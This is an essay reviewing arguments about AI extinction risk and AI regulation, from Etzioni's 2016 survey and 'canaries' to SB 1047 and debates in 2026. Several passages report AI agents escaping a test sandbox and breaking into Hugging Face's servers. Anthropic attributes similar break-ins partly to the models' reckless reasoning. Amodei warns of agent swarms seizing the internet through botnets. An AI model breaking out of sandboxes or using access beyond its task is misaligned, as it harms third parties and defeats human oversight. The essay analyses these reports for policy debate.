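Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". With the last two rows combined, 92.5% of the respondents were on his side. He published the results in MIT Technology Review, under a headline stating that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

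Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about the danger as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom would have fit the same category, since he thought expert surveys put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could equally well have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

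They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked about the threat when he surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure is more relevant than Etzioni's, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "bad" covers many outcomes short of extinction and no researcher has experience of human-level AI on which to base a probability.

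They mainly argued that a distant catastrophe can still call for preparation now. *Superintelligence* argues that people should start early because controlling a superintelligent system is hard, and it doesn't claim that the technology is close. If superintelligence were to arrive in 2045 and learning to control it took thirty years, the work would have had to begin in 2015, before Etzioni sent out his survey. Yet everyone who expected it in 2045 would have ticked "more than 25 years".

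Dafoe and Russell compared this to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. The comparison is only partly fair, because today's emissions cause some of the later warming, whereas the AI programs of 2016 were not directly adding to any future catastrophe. People who ignore a distant AI risk lose time to prepare, and how much that matters depends on how long preparation takes. The survey didn't cover preparation time either.

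They also gave a historical example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason not to treat an expert's "never" as final, but a single case doesn't show how often experts are wrong, and many predicted technologies have failed to appear.

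Etzioni answered in November 2016 and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that scientists should assess the risks of AI using data, which his survey had supplied, and that he and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He didn't respond to the most important point, which was about preparing early. The survey is reasonable evidence only that most of the respondents in 2016 didn't expect superintelligence before 2041.

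### Is the singularity too speculative?

In their 2017 essay, Oren and Amitai Etzioni made the more careful claim that the singularity was too speculative to justify slowing down AI as a whole. They objected both to government controls and to any that companies might impose on themselves.

They also gave two practical reasons against regulation. Regulating AI internationally would be very hard, because so many governments, companies and academics in different countries were already working on it. Restrictions would also cost money and lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. AI was helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions, and algorithms could search aerial footage of a disaster zone for people who needed rescue. In one study, a robot stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, and it needed no human help in 60% of the trials.

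Etzioni made the same point in his lecture by quoting Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who liked to say that the absence of AI was already killing people. When Etzioni used this kind of argument in 2016 to accuse pessimists of forgetting AI's benefits, Dafoe and Russell compared it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because cheap electricity would be so useful. Horvitz's own record supports them. He believed AI could save lives, yet he later signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

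But the nuclear comparison doesn't refute the 2017 essay, because the Etzionis were writing about restrictions. Studying meltdowns takes few resources, while halting all reactor construction would sacrifice a great deal. A slowdown across all of AI would have delayed cancer detection and collision avoidance to guard against a machine that nobody knew how to build. This is a persuasive argument against a general slowdown in 2017, but a much weaker one against narrower measures, such as research on how to control advanced systems or tests for the most capable models, since neither would have delayed the surgical robot.

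The Etzionis allowed that there might be reasons to watch vigilantly for signs of AI "running amok", and thought the singularity should be discussed at conferences and workshops for now. *Eyes on AI*, a response published in Issues in Science and Technology, agreed that fear of existential risk didn't justify regulating AI development as a whole. But it said the essay gave the false impression that AI would need very little governance, and argued that somebody still had to monitor scientific discoveries. Aguirre and colleagues were more impatient. In an opinion piece with the same title as the Etzionis' essay, they wrote that AI was evolving so quickly, and could have such a great impact, that many people would rather not wait and learn from mistakes.

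The essay doesn't define when a danger is too speculative to act on. It gives neither a probability for the singularity nor a description of the evidence that would justify acting. Without either, someone could call the danger speculative until it arrived. Etzioni tried to fill that gap three years later.

### Four canaries

In 2020 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review on how to know if AI is about to destroy civilization. He wrote that people could speculate endlessly about superintelligence, but that it was better to ask what would alert them that it was "around the corner". He called such warnings canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground because gas would kill the birds first.

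Etzioni first ruled out two candidates. One was the Turing test, in which a computer succeeds if a person can't tell it from a human in conversation. A machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late. The other was success at games such as Go, because human engineers do most of the work of framing the problem. He then proposed four signs:

- **AI that formulates its own learning problems.** A person learning to drive decides to learn, picks a target such as parallel parking, notices what went wrong and tries again. Etzioni thought that people still did all of this for the machine, which handled only "the last mile of learning".
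- **Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.** They would have to cope with unusual situations, such as someone crossing the street in a wheelchair.
- **AI doctors.** Reading scans isn't enough. The system would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, and come close to a human doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks.
- **AI that can hold a real conversation on a rich topic.** Etzioni treated this as a limited version of the Turing test. He had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know.

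His argument from these signs has four premises:

1. Human-level AI is far away. Etzioni thought that even the versatility of a five-year-old was decades off.
2. At least one of the signs will appear before human-level AI does.
3. Once a sign appears, there will be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never be allowed to do.
4. Until then, talk of superintelligence distracts people from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in credit scoring.

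Etzioni concludes that people can put off worrying about superintelligence until one of his warning signs, or "canaries", appears. This argument is better than the ones from 2014 to 2017 because he said in advance what evidence would count against him. Whether the argument works does not depend on whether any of the signs has since appeared.

*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, agrees that success at games proves little, that machines couldn't yet learn as people do, and that Etzioni's proposed signs would be real evidence that human-level AI was near. It objects to the third premise because, if the signs mean that human-level AI is near, there may not be much time left after they appear. The reply also doubts that off switches and red lines would be enough, and expects preparation to take several years and perhaps many.

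The argument depends on this premise. Waiting for the first sign is safe only if the time between that sign and human-level AI is longer than the time needed to prepare, with enough left over for people to notice the sign and agree on what it means. If human-level AI came ten years after the first sign and preparation took fifteen, preparation would have to start at least five years before the sign. Etzioni didn't estimate either length of time. He also noted that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly once machines reach human level, so there might be little chance to catch up afterwards.

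Choosing earlier signs doesn't help much. A self-driving car might match human drivers decades before anyone builds human-level AI. That would leave plenty of time, but the car would then be weak evidence that human-level AI was coming, and most people could reasonably ignore it. A sign strong enough to convince everyone would probably come late.

Signs can also appear gradually. The trophy question that Alexa struggled with is a Winograd schema, a puzzle that takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A commenter on the LessWrong reply pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, had already raised the best score on such puzzles from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Etzioni had tested a consumer product and so missed progress under way in research labs.

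The reply, written at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, compares Etzioni's reasoning to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak starts to spread. The logic is the same, although it is easier to argue for preparing for pandemics because there have been many of them. Another commenter argued that several lines of research might lead to human-level AI, and that some might produce systems that are easier to make safe. Knowing which ones is useful only long before human-level AI arrives, while researchers can still change course, a difficulty similar to the one Collingridge described.

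Etzioni also argued in the 2020 article against people who say that an outcome as bad as extinction deserves attention however unlikely it is. He compared them to Blaise Pascal, who held that it is rational to act as if God exists because the alternative might be eternal hell. Etzioni replied that one can just as easily imagine a god who sends people to hell for acting like Christians. If infinite harm outweighs any improbability, it can justify contradictory actions.

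That is a sound objection to arguments that rely on infinite harm and negligible probabilities. But Etzioni needed to show that the probability was negligible in this case, and three-quarters of the respondents to his own survey expected superintelligence at some point, which suggests it was not. The LessWrong reply notes that people wear seat belts and insure their houses against risks that are small on any given day. Etzioni also seems to have confused the chance that superintelligence arrives soon with the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe. In 2020 he had reason to think it was unlikely to arrive soon, but Bostrom's argument concerns the chance of catastrophe.

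### The debate with Max Tegmark

Etzioni has discussed these questions for years with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote the opinion piece that shared the Etzionis' title. In an early joint interview, the Seattle radio station KUOW introduced both men as having a more optimistic view of intelligent machines. Etzioni said people were really afraid and shouldn't be. Tegmark wanted more focus on the upside. Both thought AI weapons could be devastating, especially in the hands of dictators.

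Tegmark, Dafoe and Russell later signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Etzioni isn't among the hundreds of prominent signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays. A missing signature is weak evidence of anyone's opinion, but his absence is unsurprising given his later writing.

Oren Etzioni and Max Tegmark debated AI's risks in a New York Post video in October 2026. In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, an article for the technology news site GeekWire, Etzioni (2026) says they disagreed about whether that summer's breakout at OpenAI was a case of rogue AI or human error. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a system trained to look for security flaws that escaped human control and hacked another company. Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that leaving companies to regulate themselves won't work, and that nobody should give an AI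 system more access than its task requires.

The same incident can involve both "rogue AI" and "human error." If engineers leave a hole in a sandbox, the closed environment in which they test a model, they have made a mistake. If the model then goes through the hole and does something nobody asked for, it is also out of control in the sense that worried Dafoe and Russell. The choice of words matters more for what people expect next. Someone who blames human error may expect better engineering to solve the problem, while someone who blames the AI may expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable.

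Etzioni was already asking for binding rules on AI in 2017, so his agreement with Tegmark about self-regulation is not a new position. He also still thinks Tegmark is wrong about something important. What he argues about has changed more. In 2014 he compared an AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations, and in 2020 he thought people could wait for a warning before designing off switches. By 2026 he was debating why a real system had escaped and recommending limits on what such systems can reach.

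Those limits make sense whichever man is right about the breakout, because a system can't misuse access it doesn't have. They will be harder to keep as AI systems take on more work. An assistant that maintains a company's software needs much more access than one that only answers questions, and the company will usually have a commercial reason to give it more.

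## Other arguments for discounting extinction warnings

Etzioni based his argument on the nature of machines and how slowly he expected them to improve. Other critics object to the probabilities people assign to extinction, to the assumption that AI will transform society quickly, or to the effects of the warnings and the motives behind them. Most of these arguments are years old, but they came up again in September 2026, when people inside the leading companies gave the warnings.

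### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they feared a competitor would move faster. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, writes that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%.

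Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate was above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop", Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

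That Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He cited the July breakout that Etzioni and Tegmark later debated, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

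Amodei conceded to those who had wanted to wait to regulate AI that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. His botnet forecast is far short of extinction, so someone could reject Hubinger's estimate and still take Amodei's forecast seriously.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful objection to estimates like Hubinger's in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They agree that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would make preventing it a top priority for society. But they argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can justify the probability estimates.

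Most risk estimates are based on similar past events. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as candidates, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

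A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has observed a civilization-ending asteroid strike, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. These methods work because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions that no equation describes.

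That leaves judgement, and the judges disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters tried to persuade one another. They gave these chances of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

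Few of them changed their minds. Even a 0.38% risk would be alarming if the estimate were reliable, since it implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. The forecasters' average logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ by on the order of 0.0001. Luck affects the scores far more than that, so telling which forecaster was better would take something like a hundred million forecasts.

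That number depends heavily on the set-up, because the two forecasters predict different events, most of which aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would usually be enough. A track record can therefore expose someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. The more serious difficulty is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, with the example of a successful election forecaster who announces that aliens are about to land.

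They suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities at least let people check later who was right about AI's progress, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. This is a good argument for forecasting AI's progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasting too, but nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction.

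The better reply is that governments often act on dangers they can't quantify. In 1969 NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in case they had brought back microbes from the Moon. Nobody could calculate the chance of that. NASA dropped the precaution two years later, after finding no sign of lunar life. Nuclear power is a closer parallel. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered its best-known estimate of reactor accident risk reliable. It kept regulating reactors because its safety rules had never depended on that estimate.

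Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some precautions of this kind. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. But they write that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself an estimate about an event with no reference class. The argument that nobody can show the risk is 10% also applies to claims that it is close to zero. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. That principle has less force against an inexpensive testing requirement than against a ban on training new models.

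Their argument works well against Hubinger's 10%, which is a personal estimate, but not against his statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which describes work he runs. Amodei doesn't rely on a fixed probability either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with set odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

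### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they think people should see it as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

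Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what society does with it. A hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before a new model makes much difference to it, and that takes time however good the model is. They conclude that people will have a chance to notice problems and respond. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong, to drastic restrictions on development, which they argue would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

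They held to this in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative but still expect people and organizations to set the pace. They treat alignment as one defence among many, and write that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central".

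*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but points out that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Some harms also don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without Hugging Face first having to reorganize itself around them. Slow institutions may make such attacks worse, since an organization that takes years to adopt AI may also be slow to repair its software.

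AI research could also be an exception, because an AI company can speed up its own work without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan discussed this possibility in a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI can do. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, because AI can take over any task that someone can specify, but much of the work between tasks is hard to specify. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release new versions only moderately faster.

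Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He makes an important exception for AI that improves itself in a closed loop without human involvement. He considers that process a better target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training. He and Amodei disagree about how near the closed loop is, but both think it needs special care.

The essay is also a poor argument against AI laws in general. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that its reasoning doesn't extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

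### Whether extinction talk distracts from other harms

Etzioni complained in 2020 that talk of superintelligence distracts people from existing problems. Researchers in AI ethics have emphasized this argument more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They still supported regulation, and wanted rules that would make companies disclose what they build and hold them accountable for the results.

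Sinha (2026) makes the same complaint in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, saying that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the conversation about AI in September 2026. Sinha thinks this has happened at least once a year since the 2023 letter, and argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking.

The argument assumes that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people more to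 begin with.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because committees can hold only so many hearings and a single headline is much less exposure than a month of front pages. A fuller test would compare what lawmakers did about an issue such as hiring discrimination before and after a wave of extinction warnings. The distraction argument also doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. If the risk were 10%, it would deserve most of the attention it gets.

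### Panic and self-interest

Thierer has long argued that people overreact to new technology. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he describes how fear of a new medium, often on behalf of children, leads to calls for control before anyone has shown much harm. He also argues that journalists, politicians and interest groups gain from exaggerating the threat. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's Center for Data Innovation. They argued that alarm rises as a technology spreads, then peaks, and fades once people are used to it. They advised lawmakers not to write rules near the peak.

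Lind (2026) used a more recent comparison, Covid, in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, as Vance did soon afterwards. Covid killed millions of people, so it is at most an example of a bad response to a real danger.

The history of panics is a good reason to check a frightening claim before legislating, but it can't show that the claim is false. A list of panics includes only fears that came to nothing, so it leaves out lead in petrol and asbestos, where the people who worried early were right. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extinction by AI has no reference class, old fears about comic books can't show that it is unlikely.

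Other critics think companies spread fear because it benefits them. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source models. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

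Coxon is a difficult case for this theory because he told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, dismisses the danger but calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks the people who give them are sincere but deluded. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he now runs an AI company, AMI Labs.

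LeCun also says that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes were leaky. He is right about the sandboxes. But Anthropic, which at first blamed similar break-ins by its own models mainly on operational mistakes, later also blamed the models. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company concluded that faulty test setups made the break-ins possible and the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness led them to go ahead. The security researchers Hall interviewed treat the break-ins as a security problem that calls for tighter oversight.

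A company's self-interest is more useful for judging its proposals than for judging whether its warnings are true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says but finds that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators he proposes to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to. He argues that an evaluator who depends on Anthropic for access, and might want a job there, would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. His suspicion of the company leads him to ask for stronger regulation, enforced by the government.

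### Sceptics who want more regulation

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, also doubts that AI will cause extinction but supports strict rules. In 2023 he sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, according to TerraDaily. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon, though he presumes they will eventually be superintelligent. His main objection is that nobody has given a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also thinks a decade of extinction warnings has enriched the frontier companies, because investors respond to each one by putting in billions more.

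Marcus still found Coxon's description of the companies plausible and disturbing, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that in October Marcus predicted AI would cost lives and called both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. It is fair of Marcus to ask people who predict extinction how everyone would die, but the answer matters less for regulation, because a disaster that killed a million people would justify strict rules even if everyone else survived.

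Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further than Marcus and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence. He thinks it is many innovations away, if it is possible, and dismisses the idea that today's models will supply those innovations. He still thinks companies can do harm by trying to build it.

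## Regulating uses of AI but not research

Etzioni thinks only some AI regulation is premature. He wants rules for what people do with AI but opposes rules for research. He had earlier taken a similar position as a member of a seventeen-person Stanford University panel that included Brooks and Calo. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI isn't any one thing and its risks differ between fields. The panel expected industries to need their own rules over time and wanted governments to hire people who understood the technology.

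This argument against a single AI law is not an objection to AI laws in general. The panel noted that at least sixteen federal agencies already governed parts of the economy related to AI. The FDA even specified how developers of some medical software must work.

### Etzioni's rules

In his 2017 New York Times opinion piece, Etzioni proposed regulating the "tangible impact" of AI systems because he thought the field itself was too amorphous to define and rein in. Under his three rules, an AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and may not keep or pass on confidential information without the source's approval. To show why disclosure matters, he cited Jill Watson, a teaching assistant bot at Georgia Tech that students took for a person. In *Oren Etzioni*, the blogger apicciano reprints the rules and agrees with them, but wants them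 expanded to address workers displaced by AI.

By the end of 2018, Etzioni had added guidelines on weapons and bias, bringing his total to five. He set them out in *Point*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that was paired with O'Sullivan and Thierer's case for leaving most uses of AI alone.

| Subject | What Etzioni asks for | Would it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI-enabled killing machines | Yes, and probably a treaty |
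| Responsibility | The owner, operator or builder answers for what an AI does | Mostly not |
| Disclosure | An AI must reveal that it is not human | Yes, for a duty that covers every bot |
| Privacy | No keeping or disclosing confidential information without approval | Yes |
| Bias | An AI must not increase existing bias | Partly, since some discrimination is already illegal |

Etzioni mentioned new legislation only for privacy. He wanted existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to apply the guidelines, and thought a single AI regulator would probably be unworkable. The weapons rule doesn't fit that plan well, because no American agency can bind other countries. The rule is also hard to draft. In their 2017 essay, the Etzionis concede that almost all weapons software has some autonomy, and suggest exploring a ban on at least the weapons that operate with no human input.

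Responsibility is less settled than the table suggests. In 2018 Etzioni thought existing law could divide the blame for a driverless car's crash between its owner and its manufacturer. A year earlier he had wanted to amend the common law so that nobody could escape blame by saying they hadn't anticipated what their AI would do. The Stanford panel explained that such a change might be necessary because courts generally compensate only foreseeable injuries, so a blameless victim could bear the loss if an AI does something its designers didn't expect.

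A reply to the Etzionis in Issues in Science and Technology called existing laws and regulatory authorities "sadly inadequate" for AI. Etzioni accepted that some future applications would have no regulator and said society should identify them as early as possible and assign an agency to each.

### Why general-purpose models are a problem

Regulating only uses made good sense in 2016, when the Stanford panel found no "general purpose" AI and each application took years of research to build for its own task. If a company makes a program that reads X-rays, a medical regulator knows what it is for and can test it for that purpose before anyone sells it.

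The panel saw a difficulty with software components that many products share. It thought that holding every component's maker to the standards of the most critical use was neither feasible nor desirable, but it also didn't want unregulated components in safety-critical systems. A general-purpose model is an extreme case of a shared component. The same model can draft a job advert, write software or answer questions about viruses, and neither its developer nor a legislature can list everything people will do with it.

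Lawmakers who try to regulate uses of AI but not research can end up regulating almost everyone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to things like banking or employment. Because the bill counted small steps towards a decision, an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. Rules for the few companies that train frontier models would burden far fewer people.

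Regulating uses is also difficult because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be copied like any other file. If a developer publishes them or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards and run the model where no regulator will see it. thezvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that there is no way to enforce limits on use against users, "let alone on the systems themselves". That is too strong for ordinary uses, since a regulator can find and fine a bank that discriminates, but it is much closer to the truth for someone building a weapon in secret.

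Harm can also occur before anyone puts a model to use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A rule that covers only uses would have applied too late to prevent this.

Etzioni's distinction also depends on a definition of research, which he doesn't give. Publishing a paper about a learning method is clearly research. Training a frontier model is partly an experiment, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and partly a way of making a product. A law could regulate the largest training runs without restricting papers or small experiments. Governments already do something similar in biology, where laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must follow safety rules because a leak would be harmful whatever the research was for.

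### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature tried to regulate the largest training runs by passing state senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to models made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

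To be covered, a model had to meet both the computation test and the cost test, so the effective computation threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and the price then fell to a tenth, a developer could use up to 10²⁷ operations before the law applied. This answered the complaint that the law would soon cover ordinary companies. It also meant that a model as dangerous as one covered at first could have been exempt a few years later just because it cost less to train.

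Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. When a violation caused injury or damage, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

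The bill required developers to write their own protocols and take reasonable care. It did not set up a licensing system, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) emphasized. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends broad duties like reasonable care, with close supervision, while regulators still know little about frontier AI. Such duties go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but they leave developers less sure what the law requires.

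Prominent AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Andrew Ng objected that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and thought it made no sense to hold the motor's maker liable for the bomb. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also wanted to regulate applications and warned that liability for other people's misuse would stop developers from building the technology. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models and that academic research would suffer.

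Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. Hinton thought it sensibly balanced AI's promise and its risks. Bengio answered Li in Fortune, pointing out that the bill applied only to very expensive models and did not require a developer to shut down copies outside its control. Both signed a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

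Bengio was right about shutdowns, because the shutdown rule in the bill's final text covers only models "controlled by a developer". The critics had a stronger argument about open models. Before release, a developer had to consider whether modified versions could cause a critical harm. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, so a company that couldn't rule out such harm might well keep its weights private. Ng's comparison with motors is less convincing. A bomb-maker can use any motor, but the bill addressed harms that a model itself caused or materially enabled, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

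Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes as an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he argued that small, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed at the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

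### Is size a poor proxy for risk?

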